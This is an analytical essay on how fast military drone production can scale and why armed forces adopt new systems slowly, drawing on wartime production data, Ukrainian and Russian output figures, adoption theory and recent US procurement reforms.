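The American aircraft industry went through all of this in the Second World War. In May 1940 President Roosevelt set a goal of 50,000 aircraft for the whole war, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country didn't have the capacity. The industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, used monthly reports from 61 plants to explain how. Before the war most aircraft were close to handmade, and each batch was built to its buyer's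 specification. The armed forces agreed to take standard models and modify them afterwards, which let the plants switch to production lines with interchangeable parts. The busiest plants also moved about 10% of their working hours to subcontractors within six months of a jump in demand.

On average, each extra 1% of demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent, and the effect was 60 to 100% larger in plants near full capacity. A full factory has the most to gain from changing its methods, so a country whose factories are busy can still expand production quickly. But the United States was spending on an extraordinary scale, with aircraft purchases alone equal to a tenth of its pre-war GDP at the peak.

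### Doubling times before and after a shock

If output multiplies by m each year, the time it takes to double is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln m

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of robot production compares yearly production multipliers before and after a sudden rise in demand. The doubling times below follow from those multipliers. With a multiplier of 1.5, production doubles in about 20 months, and with a multiplier of 4, it doubles in 6 months.

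| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | No growth | 5 months |
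| US and EU artillery shells, after 2022 | about 1.0 | 1.7 | No growth | 16 months |
| "World FPV drones", after 2022 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months |

Epoch finds that in the most comparable cases, demand shocks raised the annual growth multiplier for production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The world made about 16 million drones in 2025, including civilian ones, and output was doubling every 33 months, which is an annual multiplier of 1.29. Epoch multiplies that by 1.4 to 2.2, which gives a doubling every 8 to 14 months.

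As a check, Epoch also looks at factories and components. If a shock came at the end of 2027, it thinks the world could be making 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without hitting hard limits, and 300 to 500 million if things went very well. It assumes people still run the factories, so it leaves out robots that build robots. Another of its projections, about 312 million drones in 2031 if current trends continue without a shock, is hard to follow because a 33-month doubling time gives only about 73 million.

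The 1.4 to 2.2 range comes from a handful of cases, and synthetic rubber and the drone row both fall outside it. The growth rate after the shock is probably more useful to an army. Excluding the drone row, output doubled every 5 to 16 months. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. That would take about a year and a half at the pace of American tanks, 27 months at that of fighters, and more than four years at that of shells.

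The drone row is almost certainly mislabelled and seems to count drones of all kinds, not just FPVs. *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (Hubina, 2025) reports the defence minister's figure of 3 million FPVs for Ukraine's forces that year, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024. World FPV production can hardly have grown by only 1.32 times a year over the same period, but that rate is close to Epoch's own trend for all drones. Three years of growth at that rate, ending at 16 million, would have started from about 7 million in 2022. That increase of 9 million is close to the 8 million or so drones that Ukraine and Russia together made in 2025, on the higher estimates. The row therefore greatly understates how fast the number of military drones has grown.

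### Ukraine and Russia, year by year

Nearly all the figures for both countries come from officials in Kyiv or Moscow, who have reasons to give large numbers.

| Year | Ukraine, drones of all types | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,000 to 5,000 | No comparable total |
| 2023 | 800,000 (official) | 140,000 (official) |
| 2024 | 2.2 million (official) | 1.4 million planned (official) |
| 2025 | At least 4 million (official) | 1.2 to 1.8 million of all types, or about 4 million FPVs alone (rival Ukrainian claims) |
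| 2026 | 7 million planned, later 10 million (official) | More than 7 million FPVs planned (Ukrainian claim) |

*Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives the Ukrainian figures for 2023 to 2025 and the first plan for 2026. The ministry repeated that plan in April, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). By July, President Zelensky was talking about 10 million (Defense News, 2026). Independent analysts expected only 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar.

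Official totals imply that Ukrainian output doubled about every 8 months from 2023 to 2024 and about every 14 months from 2024 to 2025. The doubling time for 2026 will be 9 months if Ukraine makes 10 million, 15 months if it makes 7 million, and 20 months if it makes 6 million. Growth has slowed since 2023–2024 but is still in the range of the wartime cases above.

Output grew much faster from 2022 to 2023, with a doubling time of less than two months, mainly because the base was so small. ChinaTalk's interview *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* puts that base at about 3,000 drones in February 2022, 99% of them imported whole from China. The Australian Army Research Centre puts it at 5,000 drones from seven companies.

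Counts of FPVs are easy to confuse with counts of all drones. The Australian Army Research Centre reports 4.5 million FPVs for 2025, but OSW (2025), a Polish government think tank, expected 4.5 million drones of all types that year, just over 2 million of them FPVs. The minister's figure of 3 million FPVs falls between these two FPV counts. Yearly totals also don't show short bursts of growth. According to Shephard Media's *Eurosatory 2026* (2026), Ukraine's monthly FPV production capacity rose from 20,000 in 2024 to 200,000 in 2025, doubling about every three and a half months.

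Lack of money has limited Ukraine's production more than lack of factory space. In June 2025 Zelensky said the country could make about 8 million uncrewed systems a year but couldn't afford to, according to Janes. Earlier that month his defence minister had claimed a capacity of 10 million, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to supply over 4M drones to front by year end*. Actual output that year was around half of either figure. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts capacity at more than 8 million for FPVs alone, spread over 160 companies. Claims about capacity deserve more doubt than claims about output, because a company doesn't have to prove its capacity until somebody places an order.

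Demand for FPVs is high. OSW estimates that a brigade uses several hundred a month and needs about 2,500. Ukraine also uses up most of the drones it makes. Steckler puts use at roughly 9,000 a day, and a later French Senate report puts it at nearly 15,000, or about 5.5 million a year. The army can't build up much stock at that rate, so the N in the formula for military value depends on what the factories delivered in the last few weeks.

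Russia's numbers are less certain. In September 2024 Vladimir Putin said his forces had received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and would get almost ten times as many in 2024. OECD's *Ukraine Conflict Becomes "Robots' War" with Mass Drone Deployment* (2024) gives 1.5 million for 2024, but it is unclear whether this covers each country or both together. For 2025, TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), the Ukrainian General Staff said Russia planned more than 7 million FPVs in 2026, 3 million more than the year before. That implies about 4 million FPVs in 2025, at least twice the intelligence figure for all drones. The General Staff was appealing for foreign support at the time, which is a reason to prefer a lower number, but Russian production may also have grown faster than the intelligence services realised.

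Launch counts give some independent evidence of how quickly production of long-range drones grows. Between 2024 and 2025, Russia went from launching a few hundred a month to several thousand in some months, and it launched more than 600 in a single night, according to Polytechnique Insights. Old stocks can't sustain that rate for long, so production must have risen steeply too.

If the General Staff is right about Russia, both countries planned to go from about 4 million drones to 7 million in the same year. The front would get far more dangerous, but neither side would gain a numerical advantage.

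### How much cheaper each drone gets

More output also tends to lower the price. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aircraft fell as a factory's total output of that model rose. In what people now call Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share every time cumulative output doubles:

cost after x units = cost of the first unit × x^(−b)

Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is about 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives roughly that rate for solar energy and estimates of 5 to 40% for other industries.

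By the official count, Ukraine had built about 7 million drones by the end of 2025 and planned to build 7 million more in 2026, which would double its cumulative output in one year. At a 20% learning rate, a $500 drone would cost $400 by the end of 2026, and the same budget would buy a quarter more drones. The $100 saving could instead pay for The Fourth Law's $50 to $100 guidance module, so Ukraine could guide every drone without spending more. Another 20% price cut would require building another 14 million drones. At a 5% learning rate, the price at the end of 2026 would be $475, and at 40% it would be $300.

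It is hard to tell whether building more causes the fall in cost, because low prices can also raise output by increasing sales, and manufacturing improves over time anyway. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, tried to separate these effects using American production data from the Second World War, when battlefield needs largely determined how much the government ordered. They had monthly labour figures for 152 products and plants, and cost data for more than 500 military products. Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why wartime data helps. Output peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours of work per car kept falling as the total number built rose.

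Lafond and colleagues found that experience explained about half of the fall in costs and the passage of time explained the rest. A government that doubled its orders just to lower the price should therefore expect about half the price drop that a simple Wright's law curve predicts, which would bring the $500 drone down to roughly $450. The effect of experience also varied a lot between products. It may well be weaker for drones than for most products, because makers redesign them every few months to get around jamming, and factory workers lose some of their practice with every new model.

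### American deliveries and the $50 billion request

According to a Bloomberg estimate cited by Euromaidan Press, the United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, as many as Ukraine makes in about nine days. The American stock of one-way attack drones, which fly much further than FPVs, is newer. The first American squadron of them in the Middle East dates from December 2025, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025).

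The squadron flies the LUCAS, a drone that the small company SpektreWorks copied from the Iranian Shahed. Steckler reports that SpektreWorks got a $30 million contract in summer 2025 and that the drone was in combat less than a year later. Starting from a working enemy design must have saved a lot of time.

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, more than 100 sea drones and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to Central Command that year. The effort cost about $782 million (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Russia has launched about as many long-range drones in two of its heaviest nights as Central Command received in ten months. The growth rate is impressive but means little because the starting point was close to zero.

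The 24,000 counter-drone systems may be a smaller force than they sound, because a "system" may be very small. Janes reports that the US Army bought 13,000 interceptor drones for a defence called Merops within about eight days of the start of the Iran war, and deployed just over 20 Merops sets to the region. If the Pentagon counted each interceptor as a system, more than half of the 24,000 could be single-use drones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* gives the same total without a breakdown.

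On 14 October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon was asking Congress for a one-time investment of roughly $50 billion to build autonomous and robotic systems in large numbers (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). This would come on top of $53.6 billion in the 2027 budget request, which includes $16.9 billion for buying uncrewed systems and $14.4 billion for defences against them. Together, the two requests would be a very large increase over the past year, when the Pentagon said it spent more than $6 billion on uncrewed systems. But Oliverio points out that Congress must still approve the $50 billion and that nothing commits all of it to drones.

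Hegseth also promised "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year". That is well ahead of the army's December 2025 plan for tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. He may have meant the 2027 budget year, which began on 1 October.

The plan depends on a falling price. It allows $1 billion for about 340,000 small drones, or some $2,900 each. Owen West, who now runs the Pentagon's drone programmes, told the Senate that the first order would be 30,000 drones for about $150 million, or $5,000 each. The plan stays within budget only if the average price falls by about 40% while the total order grows elevenfold, or 3.5 doublings. That is about 14% per doubling, which is within the range that Todd gives. The budget would be harder to meet if only about half of the usual fall comes from production experience.

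### Chinese parts and Western factories

Even with the money, the Pentagon would be short of parts. Chinese companies supply 90% of the American market for commercial drones and over 80% of the world market, according to Steckler, and American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare-earth minerals. Some of the electronics in motors have only two or three suppliers in the world, often none of them American. The United States and its allies lead in the advanced chips that run AI on a drone, such as Nvidia's Jetson. But each drone also needs a larger number of simple chips for its radio, sensors and flight controls, and China is on course to control that market.

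Ukraine has found it easier to take over assembly than to replace the parts. In 2022 buyers got almost all of their drones fully assembled from China, but Ukrainian companies now assemble 99% of them, according to the ChinaTalk interview. Steckler found that Ukraine still couldn't do without Chinese parts more than a year after its defence minister claimed, in June 2025, that it no longer depended on outside suppliers, including China. RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, reports that China was limiting or closely checking Ukraine's access to the permanent magnets in drone motors. China had also restricted exports of germanium, which is used in thermal sensors. RUSI adds that China was steering supply towards Russia. Two countries with equally good factories could therefore have very different output.

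Parts are less of a problem worldwide. Epoch finds that cameras, batteries and sensors are plentiful enough for a tenfold or even hundredfold rise in robot production, and that propellers and possibly chips would eventually limit drone production. A Princeton study described by Space War also judged the risks in raw materials manageable. Both findings concern global supply, so a country could still run short if its main supplier stopped selling to it.

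Avoiding Chinese parts is also expensive. Steckler quotes one manufacturer who says building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". That can't be typical, since a $500 drone would then cost $50,000. The first American order, at $5,000 a drone, suggests that American drones cost about ten times as much. Wages explain some of the gap. A Ukrainian drone company told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, against more than $5,000 for similar work in the United States. A Ukrainian model with a British partner won the first round of the Pentagon's drone competition by more than ten points. Several drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors or batteries.

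New factories take longest to build in Western countries, where armies most need them. Epoch estimates that a Chinese company with unlimited money could build a robot plant in 6 to 9 months, instead of the usual 10 to 12. Tesla began trial production in Shanghai 8 months after breaking ground. A Western plant takes two years or more, and in that time a rival whose output doubles every 8 months would increase it at least eightfold. Western companies can save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford switched a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

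This delay has little effect on small drones, because workers can assemble them in ordinary workshops, as Ukrainians did at first. It matters more for uncrewed jets, and probably for the magnets and chips that small drones need.

Companies from the car industry are now moving into drone production in France. The car maker Renault and the parts suppliers Forvia and Schaeffler have announced plans. Schaeffler, a German company, and the drone maker Delair aimed to produce about 100 drones a day by November 2026. Ukraine uses 60,000 drones in four to seven days, and Defense News reports that Renault, Forvia and Schaeffler could together make up to that many in a year if all of their plans work out.

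## Why armed forces adopt new systems slowly, and what speeds them up

A force can own plenty of drones and still not use them. In the 2010s the US Army gave RQ-7 Shadow scout drones to its attack-helicopter squadrons, and some units began going to war without them. The operators could fly the Shadows, but the drones didn't suit the way helicopter crews fought.

### Money and the capacity to change

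Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains such cases with two factors. Financial intensity is how much money it takes to adopt an innovation. Organisational capital is a force's ability to make the changes the Foreign Policy Research Institute lists, in recruiting, training or operations. Innovations differ in how much of each they require.

Albert Chavez's review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly describes several combinations of financial cost and organisational change. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but need little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Aircraft carriers need a lot of money and reorganisation, and most navies chose to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles instead of building their own. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a terrorist group has to reorganise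 around attacks that kill its own members. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not.

According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz assesses a force's organisational capital by how broadly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long ago the state last changed regime or lost a major war. A force that has recently lost a war has fewer habits worth defending. In a 2010 interview with CNAS, a Washington think tank, Horowitz said that established ways of working give particular people prestige and chances to veto change.

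The table applies both measures to three AI systems. The ratings are rough.

| System | Money | Organisational change | Likely early adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software such as Maven | Moderate: copies cost almost nothing, but data links and computing power do not | Small if staff keep their old procedures, large if 20 people replace a cell of 2,000 | Rich forces with good data, though few will reorganise around it |
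| FPV drones | Low: about $1.25 million a month for a brigade that uses 2,500 drones at $500 each | Large: new pilots, new units and officers willing to give up older weapons | Forces that are short of money and losing ground |
| Uncrewed jet | High: millions of dollars each, plus bases and crewed fighters to fly with | Fairly small while the jet flies as a wingman | A few rich air forces |

Steckler supports the last two ratings, writing that uncrewed wingmen largely extend what the US Air Force already does, while masses of cheap drones need new supply lines, training and tactics. On this view, the wingman should meet less resistance than the FPV drone even though it costs thousands of times as much.

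The first row shows a weakness in the theory, because how much an organisation must change depends partly on how it decides to use the system. Horowitz scores an innovation's organisational demands from the experience of the first force to adopt it, so nobody can score an innovation before a force has adopted it. His third sign is also debatable, since America's last lost war ended in 1975 or 2021, depending on whether Afghanistan counts as a loss. More recently, Horowitz suggested in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that effective military uses of AI could require considerable organisational change.

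### The dispute with Gilli and Gilli

Horowitz studied 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which used suicide attacks, and found that younger groups were more likely to use them. He took youth as a sign of flexibility. In *The spread of military innovations*, the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli corrected what they saw as flaws in his method and found that the case of suicide bombing no longer supported his theory.

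In a later exchange, *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out that Horowitz counted a group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had broken up long before. A group that existed only in 1983 was therefore counted as 23 years old, and one that existed only in 2005 as one year old. Of the 41 adopters, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of these may have formed to copy the attacks.

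The Gillis' other objection, which matters more for armies, is that Horowitz treated every group that didn't adopt suicide bombing as unable to, when some may have had no use for it. They measured motive by the enemy's number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers, on the theory that groups turn to suicide attacks when targets are hard to hit. When they included this measure, Horowitz's age measure was not statistically significant at the usual level in seven of nine tests.

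Horowitz replied in January 2015 that a group's founding date was the right measure, because his theory predicts that groups founded before the tactic appeared in the early 1980s will find it harder to adopt. He also objected that armoured vehicles have little to do with attacks on police stations and bases, and that the Gillis' data on them stopped in 2001. The Gillis answered that a country with many armoured vehicles probably guards its buildings well too, but admitted they hadn't proved it.

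The Gillis' statistical argument is stronger, since Horowitz's reply doesn't separate whether a group can adopt from whether it wants to. But they don't deny that organisation matters, and they drew on his work in their research on drones. Their point about motive also applies to the United States. For most of the 2010s, American forces fought opponents with few jammers and no air force, so they had little reason to buy cheap drones by the thousand.

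*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* disputes the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, concluded that drones were unlikely to redistribute military power, because they need costly support systems and experienced operators. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) added that rifle shots and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the day. Gilli and Gilli's forecast has held up only in part. Their description still fits large drones that depend on satellite links and airfields. FPV drones avoid most of the cost, but Ukraine has still had to set up more than 30 training centres for their pilots.

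### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, builds on Horowitz's theory and identifies eight barriers to adoption, including technical limits, politics, money and organisation. He bases them on his own service and on interviews with soldiers, officials and companies. He illustrates how slowly the US Army changes with its fitness test, which took from 2013 to 2025 to replace.

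| Barrier | Example | Steckler's forecast for a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the head of the army's aviation centre warned that more drones would take money from crewed aircraft | Slows the early stages, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | An army history of purchasing reforms from 1960 to 2009 found only minor improvements | Speeds up with political pressure |
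| Political obstacles | Congress has blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone for over a decade | Among the first to go |
| Industrial challenges | Builders of uncrewed ships compete with AI data centres for the same Caterpillar engines | Output rises, but missing parts stay missing |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Faster, with a minimum standard |
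| Integration | Ukrainian units jam their own drones because so many share frequencies | Stays hard |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some steps get faster, but people still approve strikes |

The barriers overlap, and a force can get past seven of them and still fail at the eighth.

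### Helicopters and drones, 2006 to 2025

The US Army's first attempt to pair helicopters with drones went well. In Iraq in 2006, a unit called Task Force ODIN flew drones alongside Apache attack helicopters. A.T. Ball, who commanded the aviation brigade involved, told Steckler that missions succeeded 80% of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95% when they worked together, though he was describing his own unit. The task force mixed armed and unarmed drones according to the mission and kept upgrading their hardware and software.

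The army did not build on that method. From 2014 it put Shadow drones and Apaches under one command, mostly to replace the scout helicopters it was retiring. It picked the Shadow because soldiers knew it and an Apache pilot could take control of it from the cockpit. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't handle the wind and rain that Apaches flew through. Pilots who were already busy were also reluctant to take on a second aircraft.

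Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, told Steckler that infantry units saw the same drone as a "valued asset" for scouting, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". So the drone's effect depended a lot on which unit had it.

The programme lasted until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Steckler blames a culture that promotes officers for persisting and reporting success, and gives junior leaders no good way to report failure. His own squadron won the army's award for best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters. In 2024, months after announcing that it would retire the Shadow, the army was still publishing papers that praised the pairing.

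Culture doesn't fully explain the failure, since the Shadow was an ageing aircraft and a better drone might have worked. But the army chose the Shadow and kept it for years after crews had lost interest. The army had not assimilated the idea nineteen years after a promising trial in combat, which is close to Dupuy's figure of twenty.

### Why Replicator delivered hundreds

Troops often wait more than ten years from the signing of a contract to the arrival of equipment, according to *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025). Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023 to get thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She wanted them to help offset China's larger output of weapons, and she wanted the Pentagon to learn to buy such systems faster.

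Two officials who worked on Replicator described to Steckler the decisions that held it back. Hicks funded it with money from the armed services instead of giving it its own budget line, to move quickly without creating new bureaucracy. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, which were slower than the alternatives. They also chose the drones by committee, and some of the officers on it may have lacked the technical knowledge. The committee's choices included the Switchblade, the $100,000 drone that made up most of the deliveries. One office managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another managed its munition.

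The Switchblade's price explains only part of the shortfall. The Pentagon planned to spend roughly $1 billion on Replicator over two years, and half of that would have bought 5,000 Switchblades. Slow contracts and limited factory capacity must account for much of the rest. Replicator also came with no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to fight with them.

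In January 2025, seven months before the deadline, senior Pentagon officials told Robertson that Replicator was on schedule, largely because of Hicks. Many people working on it outside the Pentagon thought its main fault was that it was too small, and that it needed more money and larger orders. Chris Brose, an executive at Anduril, which sells drones and would benefit from larger orders, hoped that President Biden's successors would deliver the scale it lacked. Congressional aides expected the programme to survive, with some changes.

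Replicator was not on schedule, despite a claim that it was. Still, hundreds of drones in two years is quick for the Pentagon, which often takes ten years. Replicator's planners cannot have overlooked the importance of organisation, because Horowitz himself worked on it as a Pentagon policy official. The Pentagon later moved the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

### How Ukrainian units buy, test and replace drones

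The defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that Ukraine's top commanders resisted early FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they looked low-tech. Russia gained an early advantage as a result. Demand from frontline units, which would otherwise have lost ground, eventually overcame the commanders' resistance.

Ukraine then changed how drones reach its units:

- Before 2022, a new uncrewed system took one to two years to get through testing and approval. After the invasion, many units got their first drones from volunteers and donors.
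- In April 2023, the government set up Brave1 to connect developers with money, test ranges and military users.
- In 2024, it made the Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch, so that drone officers had a command of their own.
- In 2025, brigades received money to buy drones directly, and Brave1 opened an online marketplace where units could choose models. Units could also earn points for strikes confirmed on video and exchange them for more drones.

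Approval now takes as little as two weeks, which is short enough to replace a model while the jamming that defeated it is still in use. Units also drop bad products quickly. When Steckler asked a soldier about the risk of equipment failing at the front, the soldier answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

A drawback of the points system is that it rewards what a camera can record. A crew that blows up a truck gets credit, but one that keeps enemy supply drivers off a road for a week may not. The system may also favour units that already have good drones and skilled pilots.

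Buying drones quickly did not shorten the time needed to train operators. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone operators in 2025, but soldiers say a first-person-view (FPV) drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. By comparison, the US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. Larger Ukrainian drones also need catapults, which are scarce and break after about 20 launches.

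Horowitz's theory fits Ukraine quite well. FPV drones cost little, and by his measure the Ukrainian armed forces were a young organisation, since the country had changed its government and lost territory in 2014. But the Gillises' point about motive fits even better, because the same organisation resisted FPV drones until it badly needed them.

### American reforms since 2025

The Trump administration has tried to remove several barriers at once. In April 2025 the president ordered a review of defence purchasing, and in June he issued an order on drones. In July Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed colonels to buy and test small drones for their own units, which is closer to the Ukrainian method than anything in Replicator.

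The Pentagon then abolished JCIDS, its formal process for deciding what the services needed. It also replaced its program executive offices with executives who each control a whole group of related weapons, which addresses the split responsibility for the Switchblade. Congress put parts of two reform bills, the SPEED and FoRGED Acts, into the defence law for 2026.

In his January 2026 AI strategy for the whole department, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force that gets the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The 30-day goal will be hard to meet on classified networks, judging by Michael's admission that the Pentagon couldn't quickly replace Claude in Maven.

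The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would address a different barrier, commanders who see drones as helpers for another aircraft. The Shadow's history suggests that drones do badly under such commanders, and a separate command could give drone specialists their own budget and promotions. But it might also keep drone expertise from the infantry and helicopter units that need it. Ukraine's separate branch works alongside ordinary brigades that buy and fly their own drones. An American command without similar links to other units would be weaker than Ukraine's.

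So far, most of the evidence that the reforms work concerns buying. The LUCAS attack drone was delivered quickly, for example, but its contract came through a programme that dates from 2022, so the new reforms can't be the only reason. The Pentagon has also sent far more drones to the Middle East than before. Some units are experimenting too. The 25th Infantry Division has a 13-person workshop, Lightning Lab, that builds and tests its own drones.

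None of this shows that ordinary units fight better with drones than they did in 2024. Other changes may work against the reforms. The Pentagon lost about 8% of its civilian staff in 2025, including some people who knew how to write contracts and check technical claims. The new executives have taken on work that several teams used to share. Steckler warns against expecting too much from central control, because a single office has run the F-35 fighter program since 2001 and the aircraft still had more than a decade of delays.

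### China's armed forces

Much less is known about adoption in China. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government predicted that "intelligent warfare" was coming. In April 2024 China broke up its Strategic Support Force and created separate forces for cyberspace, space and military information networks, and in September 2025 it paraded uncrewed jets and four-legged robots through Beijing. These events show what the leadership wants and what industry can build, but they are little evidence of whether an ordinary brigade can use the new systems.

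Chinese troops are also reportedly training for what Steckler calls "counter-AI warfare", which means corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Steckler believes that China has invested in the parts of spreading new technology through a military that the United States struggles with most, but he gives no figures for how many Chinese units use AI.

Horowitz's measures give mixed results for China. It has money, a huge drone industry and a leadership that can order a reorganisation without asking a legislature. But it hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and its armed forces count as an old organisation in his terms because the regime dates from 1949. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about officers who can't make decisions in unexpected situations. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman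 of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. Officers who fear for their careers may hide failures, as American officers did with the Shadow.

A parade or a contract is weak evidence that China has adopted a system. Ukrainian and Russian units find out within weeks if a drone is useless, but neither China nor the United States has had to test its AI systems against an opponent of similar strength.

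### Whether a major war would clear the way

Steckler expects a total war with an opponent such as China to remove most of the barriers. Congress would stop arguing over small budget items, and commanders would drop old habits once those habits started getting people killed. The United States created its War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Ukraine cut its approval times from years to weeks.

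Smaller wars have done less to speed up adoption. American troops in Iraq urgently requested vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. The army and the Marine Corps also took years to start serious work on a new doctrine for fighting insurgents. These wars had public attention and money, but they didn't threaten the survival of the United States. This supports Steckler's view that the size of the threat matters, although Ukraine's early reluctance to adopt FPV drones shows that even an invasion may not change minds at once.

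He expects parts shortages, hard technical problems and integration work to outlast the emergency. For example, F-16 fighters took a long time to bring into use in Ukraine, even though the aircraft was already well proven. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and Ukrainian pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived 15 months after the agreement, and pilots needed several more months, during which there were some crashes, before they could fly them consistently.

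Whether these changes come too late, as Steckler warns they might, depends on how long the war lasts. Ukraine survived the first months mostly with older weapons, which gave it time to build a drone force. The United States had two years to prepare before it entered the Second World War. The main American air campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, too short to train one class of FPV pilots to the Ukrainian standard. In a war that short, forces would fight with the organisation they already had, and only software updates and spare stocks could change much.

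Nobody can test the forecast directly. The LUCAS drone is a partial exception to the forecast, since the Pentagon awarded the contract before the war with Iran. An army can buy one simple drone quickly in peacetime if it copies a working design and accepts some risk. Steckler's warning is convincing for the much larger job of retraining hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants.

### Which delays are worth keeping

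Steckler would keep two of the barriers, testing and human oversight, in an improved form. Soldiers have died relying on weapons that had not been properly tested. The M-16 rifle jammed badly in Vietnam after the military rushed it into service, and more B-29 bombers were lost to engine trouble than to enemy fire in the Second World War. Rushing development can also delay a system. Lockheed blamed it for years of failed tests of the THAAD missile defence system, which reached its first unit in 2008, 16 years after the contract.

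Long testing doesn't guarantee success either. The Fire Scout went through six years of development and assessment, but it had a series of accidents the year after it was cleared, and the navy dropped it from its plans in 2024. Steckler proposes matching the test to the system. Soldiers can try out a cheap drone in the field and throw it away if it fails, but an uncrewed jet needs years of evaluation.

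In May 2025 the Pentagon instead cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%. A RAND study that Steckler cites puts testing at 21% of development costs for aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, so even abolishing all tests would save only about a fifth of an aircraft's development cost. The cuts are especially risky for AI, because an enemy will try to fool its sensors and corrupt its data, and testers need to try these attacks before the enemy does.

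Steckler accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as shooting down a missile heading for a city. He wants people to make decisions that involve a risk to civilians, and a named person to answer for each use of force. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which allows many arrangements. Steckler argues, plausibly but without a case to prove it, that handing more decisions to machines would make wars easier to start and push rivals to hand over more decisions too.

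There is evidence that people won't use software they don't trust. In 2024, while American warships were fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, one captain postponed an AI software update because he wasn't sure how the system would behave in combat. The update was ready to install, but doctrine and training hadn't given him enough reason to rely on it.

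## How capability spreads to rivals and smaller powers

If a rival stole the software update that the captain postponed off Yemen, it would have the same trouble he did deciding whether to trust it. Software, parts and whole weapons can move between countries within days, but the skill to use them well usually spreads more slowly. Capability reaches other states and armed groups by at least seven routes.

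| Route | What the receiver gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A working weapon, often with training and spare parts | The ability to make it, and supplies if the seller stops |
| Captured equipment | The shape, the parts and the weaknesses | Production methods, and any software it can't unlock |
| Espionage | Designs, source code or a model's parameters | The unwritten know-how of the people who made it |
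| Commercial parts | Cameras, motors and processors that factories already make | Any guarantee that deliveries will continue |
| Published research | An idea, and proof that it works | Computing power, data and many practical details |
| Open-weight models | A complete working model | Its training data, and a military system to put it in |
| Distillation | Much of a stronger model's behaviour | Some of its breadth, and a way to overtake it |

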